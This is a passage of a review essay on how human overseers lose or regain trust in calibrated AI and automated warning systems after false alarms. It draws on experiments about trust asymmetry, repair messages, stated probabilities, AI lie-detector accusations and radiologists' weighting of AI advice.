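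The 95% figure covers only the reports that moved, which guarantees a larger average movement, so it does not show that people update almost perfectly when they pay attention. People may also change their minds without changing their reports, because they round their answers, get bored with the slider or think a small change not worth recording. Still, some people do seem to have failed to learn. Those who never changed a report ended their tasks an average of 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else, although they had seen equally surprising outcomes.

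The reanalysis offers weak evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do. For equally surprising outcomes, the odds that a report would change were 12% lower after the AI was right than after it was wrong. A rule with separate reactions to good and bad news best described 26% of the participants' runs of ten answers, second only to a rule of no change, at 36%. But Biswas and colleagues warn that people who already trusted the AI had little room to move up after a success. And when the researchers simulated people who followed the good-and-bad-news rule, their method identified it only 40% of the time.

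For a warning system, how the loss of trust is spread across overseers matters as much as the average loss. Ten overseers who each lose a little trust will probably all keep responding to warnings. If nine lose none and the tenth gives up on the system entirely, the average loss may be the same, but nobody responds to warnings on the tenth overseer's ward.

### Advice from a source nobody explains

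Overseers often don't know how a system produces its alerts or how often it is right. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this situation in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (the "data-generating process", here whatever produces the advice). They showed each of 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Participants then saw an AI assistant's advice, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answers.

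Across the experiment's 60,252 pairs of beliefs, the AI was right 76% of the time and participants' first answers were right 62% of the time, yet participants left 79% of their answers unchanged. Revision raised their accuracy to only 66%. Half of the participants had read how accurate the AI was, and they revised their beliefs in much the same way as the rest. Participants never learned anyone's true age, so the experiment can't test how people react to errors that someone points out to them.

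The researchers fitted a flexible version of Bayes' rule in which a weight of 1 means evidence counts in full. People gave the AI's recommendation a weight of 0.51 and their own first belief 0.78. They again appear to have reacted to the recommendation about half as much as they should have.

Some of the reactions behind that average were too large and others were too small. The last column below shows the results of Bayes' rule using the AI's actual record. The AI gave the "over 21" recommendation for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under.

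| First belief that the person is over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average change | Change under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | +29 points | +4 points |
| About 45% | Over 21 | +8 points | +24 points |
| About 55% | Under 21 | –8 points | –32 points |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | –20 points | –7 points |

People who were unsure revised their beliefs too little, and people who were nearly certain revised theirs too much when the AI contradicted them. The second group's large revisions may have been more reasonable than the table suggests. Given how often first answers were wrong, many of these people were probably overconfident, and revising a lot corrected that. An alert about a rare harm usually reaches someone who thinks the harm very unlikely, so overseers may at first give such alerts more weight, on average, than Bayes' rule warrants.

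The last column is also only one possible standard. It assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's, but both judged the same photograph, and a face that misleads one may mislead the other. Kovach and colleagues point out that if we let people hold any view about how the AI handles a particular photograph, Bayes' rule can justify any change from any starting belief short of certainty. We often can't say whether people have overreacted unless we know how they think a source works.

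Some recommendations must have looked absurd even without feedback, but they seem to have reduced participants' reliance on the AI very little. The researchers identified 3,122 cases in which a participant was at least 90% sure, the AI disagreed and the participant barely moved in response. On the next photograph, participants changed their answers 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. Most of that gap arose because such cases tend to involve people who seldom change their answers. After the researchers allowed for this, the drop was only 0.7 percentage points, which was not significant. Movement towards the AI's recommendation, a related measure, did fall significantly, but also by only 0.7 points.

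### Reasonable updating from a wrong idea of "good"

Even if people generally react too little to evidence, a calibrated warning system can lose more trust than it should when overseers are mistaken about what a good system looks like. Suppose an overseer gets alerts without probabilities, or ignores the probabilities, and assumes that 80% of a good system's alerts come true. The overseer then expects an alert to be false 20% of the time if the system is good and 99% of the time if it is useless. Given those beliefs, one false alarm should cut the overseer's odds that the system is good to about a fifth of their previous value.

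An overseer who reacted half as strongly, by taking the square root of that multiplier, would still multiply the odds by 0.45 after each false alarm. The right multiplier for a calibrated 15% alert is 0.86. After ten false alarms, the overseer's odds would be about 0.0003 of their starting value, when they should be 0.22 of it. The overseer would abandon a good system despite updating more cautiously than Bayes' rule requires. An expectation of 80% may not be unusual, since newcomers to the airline task expected a model to rank 61% of states exactly right.

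## Does trust return after a mistake?

The harm from losing trust depends partly on how long the loss lasts. Research on public attitudes to risk gives reason for pessimism. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. Bad news about nuclear power lowered people's trust far more than good news raised it. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found the same pattern when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food.

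Existing trust seems to matter too. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which people's reactions to news depended on how much they already trusted the nuclear industry or the food supply, as well as on whether the news was good or bad. A warning system with a good reputation may therefore keep people's trust through more false alarms than a new one would. But the surveys asked about news of whole industries, which differs from watching one source succeed and fail.

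### Counting hits

A simple learning rule shows what the asymmetry could do to a warning system. The rule is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from data. Let T be an overseer's trust, from 0 to 1. After a true alarm, trust rises by a fraction a of the gap that remains below 1. After a false alarm, it falls by a fraction b of itself:

true alarm: new T = T + a(1 − T)

false alarm: new T = T − bT

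If a share h of the alarms are true, the rises and falls balance when ha(1 − T) = (1 − h)bT. Trust therefore settles near

T = ha / (ha + (1 − h)b).

If h is 0.15, trust settles near 0.15 when a and b are equal, and near 0.08 when a false alarm counts twice as much as a true alert (b = 2a). Suppose the overseer treats trust as the chance that the next alert is true, and a precaution costs a tenth as much as the loss. They would keep taking precautions at 0.15 but stop at 0.08. The switch happens when b is about 1.6 times a, so a fairly mild asymmetry would make a good system useless.

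Even the overseer whose trust settles at 0.15 has learned only how often the alerts come true, not how useful they are. The rule ignores the probabilities the system forecast, so the overseer would trust the system just as much if it had given every one of those events a 90% chance. The rule also ignores the stakes. A system that warned only of trivial faults and was right nine times in ten would earn trust of 0.9, though its warnings might save nothing.

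People seem to favour the option that is usually better, even when it is worse on average. The first of the five experiments in *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* found this bias in the advice that experienced participants gave. Ignoring a 15% alert is likewise usually better but worse on average when the precaution is a small enough burden.

An overseer who loses trust faster than they gain it gives false alarms too much weight relative to true ones. Under Bayes' rule, one true alarm issued at a stated probability of 15% can outweigh 17 false ones.

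### Five confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) followed people's reactions over 60 rounds of a betting game. In each round, participants saw a question with a fictional premise, a simulated AI system's answer, and the system's stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned whether they were correct.

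In the control group, the system was right about 70% of the time, and its stated confidence tended to be higher when it was right. Other groups saw ten rounds like the control group's, then one to nine wrong answers with stated confidence of 70% to 100%, then normal rounds until the end.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Correct decisions after round 40 |
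|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single confident error had no significant effect on bets. Five errors lowered bets by an estimated 1.4 cents, and bets had not recovered when the experiment ended 45 rounds later. Further errors did not lower bets further, but they did reduce people's later earnings.

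After round 40, people who had seen five confident errors were almost as good as the control group at deciding when the system was right, but they still bet about a fifth less. They seem to have relearned how to use the system without regaining the confidence to bet as much on it. An overseer could likewise understand a system well and still hesitate to act on its output.

Underconfidence damaged trust less than confident errors did. Another group saw five right answers with stated confidence of only 10% to 40%, and their bets fell much less. They still earned only about 4.2 cents a round afterwards, compared with 4.0 after five confident errors and 5.2 in the control group.

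The control group's bets rose over time even though the system was wrong in nearly a third of rounds. However, its stated confidence gave those participants unusually good information. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the system calibrated, but in their setup every answer above 55% confidence was right and every answer below 45% was wrong, so participants could learn to spot most of the errors in advance. An overseer who gets 20 alerts, all at 15% confidence, can't tell from that number which three are true, so the result may not carry over to imperfect warning systems.

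### Early errors and familiar ones

Trust can recover after an early mistake. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, analysed the decisions of 87 people in the UK who played the manager of a flood protection organisation. In each of ten rounds, participants forecast a river's level, saw a forecast from either "an algorithm" or "an expert", and could then revise their own. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and following it cost participants 30% of their starting money, but the advice in the remaining rounds was good.

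After the error, the weight participants gave the algorithm's advice fell no more than the weight they gave the expert's. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.28 more than the weight on the expert's, or 0.32 after the researchers allowed for participants' initial expectations.

This is evidence against a lasting loss of trust, but it isn't strong. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed an extra penalty on the algorithm of around 0.2 immediately after the error. Participants also saw, beside each forecast, the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have helped them recognise the first error as an exception.

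Even a temporary loss of trust can be harmful. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who saw outcomes generally came to trust an accurate AI system more. But when they trusted it and it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust fell in the next task and their own predictions got worse.

People may also adapt to errors that follow a pattern. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews earlier work in which people's trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions, although its error rate stayed the same. Professional dancers came to trust an erratic robot as they learned to anticipate its movements. The review suggests that people adapt more easily to repeated failures of one type than to varied, unpredictable ones. Such adaptation is less likely with warnings of rare harms, because if overseers could predict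 which alerts would be false, designers could program the system not to send them, leaving only the unpredictable ones.

When only 15% of alerts are true, false alarms come in long runs. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), language models playing a series of games became more suspicious of a partner after two failures in a row than after two spaced apart. People may not react to spacing in the same way.

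The flood forecaster could regain people's trust with nine good forecasts in a row. If a calibrated system issues alerts at 15% probability, the chance that its next three will all be true is only about one in 300. Overseers who need a run of correct alerts before they trust a system again may never get one.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

Designers have tried to restore trust faster by having machines apologise, explain themselves, deny fault or promise to do better. Much of the evidence comes from robots. Esterwood and Robert compared these messages with no repair attempt in a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. They found a statistically significant benefit, and apologies and explanations worked best. But Esterwood considered the benefit too small to be useful in practice, according to the University of Michigan article *Study finds robots struggle to repair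 broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025).

That average covers mixed results. In *Having The Right Attitude* (2022), Esterwood and Robert had already counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it did not.

*When Robots Say No* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. It followed two groups of 19 people after a robot did something designed to break their trust. By the end, trust had nearly returned to its earlier level among people who received an explanation, with an average score of 7.89. Among those who received no explanation, it recovered only partly, to 6.21. The difference was significant (p = .026), but it is based on ratings from 38 people.

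Trust in alerts may be especially hard to repair because alerts provide only information. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) compared robots that delivered things with robots that gave information, in tasks modelled on construction work. Failures at giving information lowered trust more than failed deliveries did, and apologies restored less of it. Participants aged 18 to 24 soon lost the trust that an apology had restored, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it.

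According to the literature review in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as failures accumulate, and denying fault can be worse than not trying to repair trust at all. In the online experiment reported in *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot that broke a promise lost significantly more trust than one that gave a general apology.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users broadly preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but disagreed about which kind of apology suited a hallucination, in which a chatbot makes something up. These preferences are about wording, and someone who likes an apology may still not use the chatbot again.

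### Watching a system improve

Evidence of improvement has changed people's behaviour as well as their feelings. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) asked 452 online participants to act as call centre managers and forecast the number of calls on particular days. After eight practice rounds, participants made a ninth forecast for a bonus, saw advice from an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software", and could then revise their forecast.

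Some participants saw no advice during practice. Others saw an adviser whose error stayed between 4.5% and 6.3%, or one whose error shrank from 12% to 4.5%. The table shows the average weight they gave the advice in the final round.

| Adviser | Performance not seen | Steady errors seen | Shrinking errors seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Software | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

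People who had seen the software make steady errors gave its advice little more than half the weight that newcomers did. The same errors caused no such loss for the human expert. A direct comparison of the two steady advisers fell just short of statistical significance, but seeing steady errors had a significantly different effect on people's use of the software than on their use of the expert. Software that visibly improved kept most of its influence, even though its average error during practice was larger than the steady software's (6.3% against 5.5%).

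Some of the drop in reliance was probably justified. In a pretest, people's own forecasts were off by an average of 5.5%, the same as the steady adviser's. If two forecasters are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the best policy is to average their forecasts, giving each a weight of 0.5. By that standard, newcomers relied on the software too much, and people who had seen its steady errors relied on it only slightly too little. Preferring the improving software also made some sense, since its forecasts were a little better than the steady software's by the later practice rounds.

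Labelling an algorithm as "learning" may be enough to make people use it more. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments in which 1,167 people could earn money by making good choices in financial or healthcare tasks. They used algorithms with a "learning" label more than algorithms without one. Once the advice was accurate enough, further gains in accuracy also increased the use of labelled algorithms more than that of unlabelled ones.

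A calibrated warning system can still improve by better distinguishing risky cases from safe ones. Suppose the system in the earlier example learned to catch the same 75 harms with 300 alerts instead of 500. Its average predicted probability could then be 25%, and overseers would see 225 false alarms instead of 425. But some harms are so hard to predict that a system soon stops improving. Its record will then look like that of the steady software, and a "learning" label would encourage overseers to expect improvement that won't happen.

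### Catching someone else's mistake

An AI system might also earn trust by catching people's errors. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested this with 157 participants who played students choosing courses with a human adviser. In half of the conditions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser failed to notice at first. Depending on the condition, the adviser then found the problem by checking a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the choice, or got an alert from an AI assistant that automatically monitored the conversation. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

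The adviser lost much of participants' trust despite the correction. Without AI, participants rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 85 out of 100 when there was no error and 64 when there was one. When the adviser called in the AI, the ratings were 83 and 67. Willingness to use the adviser again fell by about 2.0 points on a seven-point scale without AI, 1.2 when the adviser called in the AI, and 0.6 when the AI monitored automatically. The drops were smaller with AI, but not significantly so.

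Participants who saw the AI assistant catch an error trusted it about as much as those who saw no error. Trust in the adviser and the AI as a team fell on two of three questions.

People penalized the human adviser 20 points for a mistake the adviser promptly corrected, which seems inconsistent with the idea that people readily forgive human errors. But the experiment did not include an AI that made a mistake, and an AI might have lost even more.

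A warning system has its best chance to earn trust when it catches a real problem. If true alarms did not raise trust, the fraction a in the learning rule would be zero and trust could only fall. Kim and colleagues' result is far from enough to show that true alarms don't raise trust. Participants gave their ratings after a single interaction with an AI that was always right. They never saw why it had objected or how confident it was, and they did not have to decide whether to act on an alert.

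### Nothing to apologise for

Designers write repair messages for machines that have done something wrong, but a calibrated system has done nothing wrong when a 15% alert turns out to be a false alarm. An apology would suggest that the system should not have sent the alert, and would encourage overseers to expect a good system to be right nearly every time. In the example of 10,000 cases, the system would also have to apologise 425 times, and the robot research suggests that the apologies would lose their effect long before then.

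Promising no more false alarms would be worse, since the next alert has an 85% chance of being false. The designers could keep the promise only by making the system warn less often, which would mean giving no warning of risks that are worth a precaution.

Telling the overseer that the alert wasn't wrong would be accurate, but it might sound like an excuse. The robot studies offer little guidance because the machines in them had failed, and a true denial may work differently.

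The most suitable message seems to be an explanation. It could tell the overseer why the case looked risky, that about 17 in 20 such alerts end without harm, and why the precaution is worth taking anyway. Giving it with the alert, before anyone knows the outcome, should make it sound less like an excuse. The repair experiments don't test this because they start from a failure, so the small benefits of explanations in those experiments may not carry over.

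Apologies are still appropriate when something has actually gone wrong, such as a broken sensor. If a hospital reserves them for these cases, its staff can learn which false alarms are a reason to trust the system less.

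## Does stating a probability protect a source when the event does not happen?

An alert that gives a 15% chance of harm implies that harm is unlikely, so in principle the overseer shouldn't see a harmless outcome as a mistake or find the source less credible. The closest tests come from weather forecasting, where researchers have given people the same forecasts with and without probabilities.

### Salt for $1,000 or risk $6,000

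LeClerc compared ways of presenting a forecast in three experiments before the salting experiment that varied false alarms. In these three, salting cost $1,000 of virtual money, as in the later experiment, but the penalty for not salting on a freezing night was $6,000 instead of $5,000. Salting was therefore worth the cost whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%.

In the first experiment, 304 students each made 120 nightly decisions and could win money by managing their budgets well. Everyone saw a predicted temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). Others also saw a computer program's advice on whether to salt, and a control group saw only the temperature. The predicted temperature was off by an average of 3.3°F on half of the nights and 6.5°F on the other half. The probabilities reflected the larger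 errors and stayed roughly calibrated.

The table covers students who saw the better forecasts first. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 5, and extra cost is the expected cost of a night's decision minus the expected cost of the best decision.

| Shown with the temperature | Trust | Extra cost, better forecasts | Extra cost, worse forecasts | Salted needlessly (10–16% chance) | Wrongly left unsalted (17–23% chance) |
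|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2.58 | $91 | $355 | 10% | 65% |
| Frequency | 2.82 | $89 | $320 | 21% | 54% |
| Advice | 2.21 | $127 | $459 | 22% | 51% |
| Nothing | 2.14 | $140 | $521 | 30% | 51% |

Students who saw the chance of freezing, in either form, trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions than the control group. Advice alone improved neither trust nor decisions, although the program applied the correct 17% rule. Students abandoned this program after about three nights. With the better forecasts, 25 of its 42 recommendations to salt were false alarms.

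Worse forecasts led to worse decisions in every group, but less so among students who saw probabilities. Their trust fell about as much as other people's, with no significant difference, but they had better information. On the nights with worse forecasts, the chance of freezing was always at least 26%, so salting was always right, but only people who saw the probabilities could tell. LeClerc compared 22 matched nights on which salting was worthwhile under both kinds of forecast. As the forecasts got worse, people who saw probabilities salted more often (72% of nights, up from 64%), while people who didn't salted less often (58%, down from 63%).

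The remaining students saw the worse forecasts first, and the advantage of probabilities disappeared for them. Their trust averaged 2.02 at the start and 2.36 after the forecasts improved, compared with 2.86 among people who began with the better forecasts. About two-fifths of the gap closed within a month of virtual nights, so LeClerc's conclusion that lost trust could not be regained is a little too strong. But the students made worse decisions in that month than people who had started with the same forecasts. Stating calibrated probabilities did not protect a source that was very uncertain at the start.

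### Just above the threshold

The last column of the table shows that stating a percentage may make people less likely to act on alerts about unlikely harms. When the chance of freezing was 17–23%, students who saw a percentage left the roads unsalted on 65% of nights, compared with 51% for the control group. When asked about their strategy, a minority described a cut-off, which averaged about 31% among those who had seen percentages and about 27 days in 100 among those who had seen frequencies. Only two of the 155 people in these groups mentioned weighing the cost of salting against the penalty.

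LeClerc suggests two reasons for this gambling. People often risk a larger loss to avoid a certain smaller one. They also come to underestimate the probability of an unlikely event after repeatedly seeing it not happen.

An overseer whose personal cut-off is 30% will not act on a 15% alert, even if they fully trust the number and the precaution is easy to take. Stating a probability can therefore help the source's reputation while making people less likely to take the precaution.

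LeClerc's second experiment, with 164 students in the analysis, tested whether it helps to explain why the precaution pays. One group read the calculation behind the 17% rule. Another read that it was fine to salt on a night that turned out not to freeze, because the penalty was so large that following the advice would pay in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved trust or the expected cost of decisions. Advice without an explanation helped somewhat near the threshold, where students who received it made the wrong choice 35% of the time, compared with 41% for the control group. The explanations appeared only in the instructions and between virtual months, and students never saw the chance of freezing on a particular night. An explanation beside each alert might work better.

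The third experiment combined advice with probabilities. Among the 170 students in the analysis, the expected cost of a night's decision was $1,034 with advice and a percentage, $1,054 with advice and a frequency, and $1,121 with only a temperature. LeClerc considers the combination the best format. But the experiment had no group that saw probabilities without advice, so this conclusion depends on comparing different experiments. An earlier summary of the work, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011), reports that adding advice to probabilities brought no further improvement.

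Combining the probability with advice also did not solve the problem just above the threshold. Students who read, in effect, that there was a 20% chance of freezing and that they should salt the roads still left them unsalted on 60% of such nights.

### Forecasts that change

A hospital's alert may rise from 15% to 40% as test results arrive. Forecasters sometimes avoid such revisions for fear of looking unreliable. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, examined whether this fear is justified. They analysed the decisions of 398 students who advised schools on whether to close for snow. For each of 130 decisions, the students saw forecasts made two days and one day ahead. The penalty was 2 points for closing and 6 for staying open through six or more inches of snow, so closing was the better choice when the chance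 of that much snow was above a third. Half of the students saw that chance as well as the predicted depth.

Trust averaged 3.99 out of 6 with probabilities and 3.82 without them, a small but significant difference. Each inch of error in the later forecast raised the odds of a lower trust rating by 13% among people who saw probabilities and by 17% among those who didn't. In this experiment, stating a probability slightly reduced the loss of trust after a wrong forecast.

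Revisions did not lower trust, which rose slightly with the size of the change. People's own estimates depended about ten times as much on the later forecast as on the earlier one. But most revisions predicted more snow, and in 72% of those cases even more fell than the revised forecast predicted, so the changes looked justified. In more controlled experiments by the same laboratory, revisions lowered trust, though less than inaccuracy did.

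Burgeno and Joslyn also describe an earlier experiment in which the event happened half the time whatever probability the forecast gave. Adding probabilities had no benefit in that experiment, so people don't seem to give a source credit merely for stating a probability.

Research on health advice also suggests that admitting uncertainty early helps. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, showed 800 people a fictitious health authority's statement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. They found that communicating uncertainty protected the authority from losing trust when the finding changed. According to *Brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance*, warning people that advice may change can have a similar effect.

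### Bad luck in Karnataka

Students may be unusually comfortable with percentages. In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) studied 1,212 coffee farmers in Karnataka, India. In one game, farmers compared rain forecasts for two villages, such as a 60% chance and a 90% chance, and chose where a trader should sell hot tea. They then staked one to five points on their choice. The researchers drew the weather at random from the stated probabilities, so the forecasts were calibrated by design and any apparent error was due to chance.

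Farmers still reacted to the errors, even though those who had chosen well were told in the game that their advice had been good, regardless of the weather. They chose the better village 87.5% of the time after a forecast that had come true, and about 3 percentage points less often after one that had not. They also staked 0.2 to 0.3 points less, from an average of 4.2. These reactions were small, and the lower stakes may partly reflect caution after losing points. In another version of the paper, Surendra and colleagues report that farmers who had experienced false alarms were also willing to pay less for a real forecasting service.

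The researchers then followed such a service, which phoned more than 27,000 farmers every five days with a recorded forecast. After a false alarm, in which the forecast favoured rain and none fell, a farmer was 4.5 percentage points less likely to answer the next call than the same farmer at other times, down from about 61%. The drop appeared both in villages that received only a predicted amount of rain and in villages that also heard the chance of rain. The researchers adjusted for recent rainfall, since farmers may have had less use for rain forecasts during dry spells.

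To explain why some errors do more damage than others, Surendra and colleagues model trust as a running average:

new trust = (1 − w) × old trust + w × a.

Here a is 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it didn't, and w is the weight on the latest outcome, which shrinks as forecasts accumulate. If w were 0.2 for the first forecast and 0.02 for the tenth, an error in the first would lower trust from 0.5 to 0.4, but an error in the tenth would lower it only from 0.5 to 0.49.

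The service's records fit this pattern. When the first five forecasts had all been correct, a later false alarm had a 36% smaller effect. We can't expect a system that warns of rare harms to start this well, because most of its early alerts will be false alarms.

Some farmers also received a call every two weeks explaining, for instance, that an 80% chance of rain means rain eight times out of ten. Incorrect forecasts were associated with farmers answering fewer calls, and the explanations offset only about a tenth of that drop. Farmers who received the explanations also had an overall answering rate for forecast calls about 3 percentage points lower, apparently because they tired of phone calls. The researchers estimate that the explanatory calls would not have raised the answering rate even if every forecast had been wrong.

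### Words, percentages and the 50% line

Surendra and colleagues counted a forecast as incorrect if it gave an event at least a 50% chance and the event didn't happen. Researchers need a rule like this, but many people seem to actually read probabilities this way, treating anything above 50% as a "yes" and anything below it as a "no". The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election, and when he won, many people said the site had been wrong.

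An overseer who reads 15% as "no" won't be disappointed when no harm follows, so most alerts won't damage the source's reputation. But the overseer will also see no reason to take a precaution, and will blame the source on the rare occasions when harm comes. The message is also confusing, because getting an alert suggests that harm will follow, but the overseer reads the number in it as "no".

People don't always make this mistake. Almost every probability in LeClerc's first experiment was below 50%, yet students who saw the probabilities salted on 77% of the nights when salting was worthwhile. The probability at which they started salting was too high, but still well below 50%.

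People can also misunderstand what a percentage refers to. Someone may take a 30% chance of rain to mean rain over 30% of the region, or for 30% of the day, when it means rain on 30% of days like this one. Surendra and colleagues worried that farmers would confuse the chance of rain with the amount, and designed their game to prevent this. An overseer might similarly mistake a 15% alert for a warning of mild harm. Wording such as "15 out of 100 patients like this one" makes the meaning plainer, although frequencies did not significantly outperform percentages in the salting experiment.

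A source probably loses more credibility when it states a probability in words instead of numbers. In *When unlikely outcomes occur* (2019), Jenkins, Harris and Lark studied how people judge a forecaster after an event the forecaster called unlikely happens. The forecaster lost the least credibility when the prediction was a number. In *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* (2021), Jenkins and Harris found that the direction of the wording also matters. "There is a chance that the patient will collapse" points towards the event, and "it is unlikely that the patient will collapse" points away from it, though both could describe a 15% risk. People thought less of a communicator when the outcome went against the direction of the words. An alert has to point towards the harm to prompt action, so most outcomes will go against its wording. Giving the number as well should reduce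 the loss of credibility.

People don't seem to resent uncertainty itself. Across 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons found in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) that people preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure", but didn't rate advisers lower for giving probabilities or ranges. A warning system can therefore state a 15% chance without adding that it may be mistaken.

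### Confident accusations

To act on an alert that someone is probably lying, stealing or sabotaging something, the overseer may have to accuse that person.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, studied how people treat verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector. Their 373 participants first learned that the AI was right either 54% or 89% of the time. Each then read ten statements about experiences such as surgery or a car accident, half of them lies. A slider beside each statement showed the AI's verdict and confidence, and participants then gave their own verdict on an identical slider.

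When the AI judged a statement to be a lie, people's verdicts averaged 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's on a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true). When it judged a statement truthful, their verdicts were only 5 points closer to "lie". The gap also grew with the AI's confidence. After very confident accusations, the gap averaged 40 points for the less accurate AI and 26 for the more accurate one.

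Loconte and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to confident accusations, but part of the pattern comes from how the gap is measured. Someone who ignored the AI and always chose 50 would be about 5 points from a hesitant verdict and 45 points from a very confident one. People's final verdicts are more informative, and one can estimate them by adding the reported gaps to the AI's approximate position.

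| AI's verdict | AI's position | People's average, 54% accurate AI | People's average, 89% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, very confident | 5 | 45 | 31 |
| Lie, undecided | 45 | 51 | 53 |
| True, undecided | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| True, very confident | 95 | 72 | 80 |

Confident accusations did persuade people. With the more accurate AI, verdicts were 22 points closer to "lie" after a very confident accusation than after a hesitant one. When the AI judged a statement true, the same difference in confidence moved verdicts 17 points towards "true". People ended up further from the AI's accusations than from its "true" judgments mainly because they leaned towards believing the speaker to begin with. Loconte and colleagues mention this as one explanation, along with people's tendency to overestimate their ability to spot lies.

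The presumption reduced accuracy. Given one true statement and one lie, the better AI would rate the true one as more truthful about 90% of the time, and the people it advised would do so 76% of the time. But this experiment can't show how people respond to calibrated confidence, because the researchers assigned the AI's confidence at random, so its low-confidence verdicts were right as often as its high-confidence ones. Participants also earned nothing for accuracy, and their false accusations harmed no one.

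Outside the laboratory, doubting an accusation is often sensible. If only one statement in 20 is a lie and a detector is right 89% of the time about both lies and truths, only about 30% of its accusations will be correct. But a calibrated alert already accounts for how rare dishonesty is. An overseer who receives a 15% alert about an employee and lowers it to 5% because employees are rarely dishonest has counted that rarity twice.

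The harm of a false accusation belongs in the decision about how to respond to an alert, and it may justify a gentler response. Suppose that quietly checking the records costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, while suspending an innocent employee costs half as much as the loss. A 15% chance of wrongdoing then justifies the check but not the suspension. Overseers may also be less resistant to an alert that recommends only a check, because they don't have to accuse anyone.

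Overseers usually receive alerts without asking for them, which may also affect whether they heed them. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024) in which people who chose to see a lie detector's verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than people who were shown one without asking.

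## Do professional overseers discount machine alerts?

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, for whom a wrong answer had minor consequences. People who judge alerts for a living have training, and their mistakes can harm a patient or a defendant. They also often have information that the machine lacks, so they may be right to reject an alert. The national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment took little advice from machines or people, but there were only 70 of them.

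Most field studies measure how much alerts influenced professionals but not how much they should have, so these studies can't show that professionals discount alerts.

### Radiologists and a Bayesian standard

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, recruited through companies that read scans remotely. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients, giving the probability of each abnormality and saying whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Because most of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

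By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities brought their answers about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

The researchers then estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each kind of evidence, using a flexible version of Bayes' rule:

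log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before).

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, b and d both equal 1. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists' b was 0.26 and their d was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight.

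In the earlier example, an overseer who starts from the overall risk of 1% and receives a calibrated 15% alert should believe the risk is 15%. With the radiologists' weights, they would believe it is about 3.6%. That is far below the 10% at which a precaution becomes worthwhile, so they would skip one they should take. This is an extrapolation, since the researchers estimated the weights from two fairly common kinds of abnormality.

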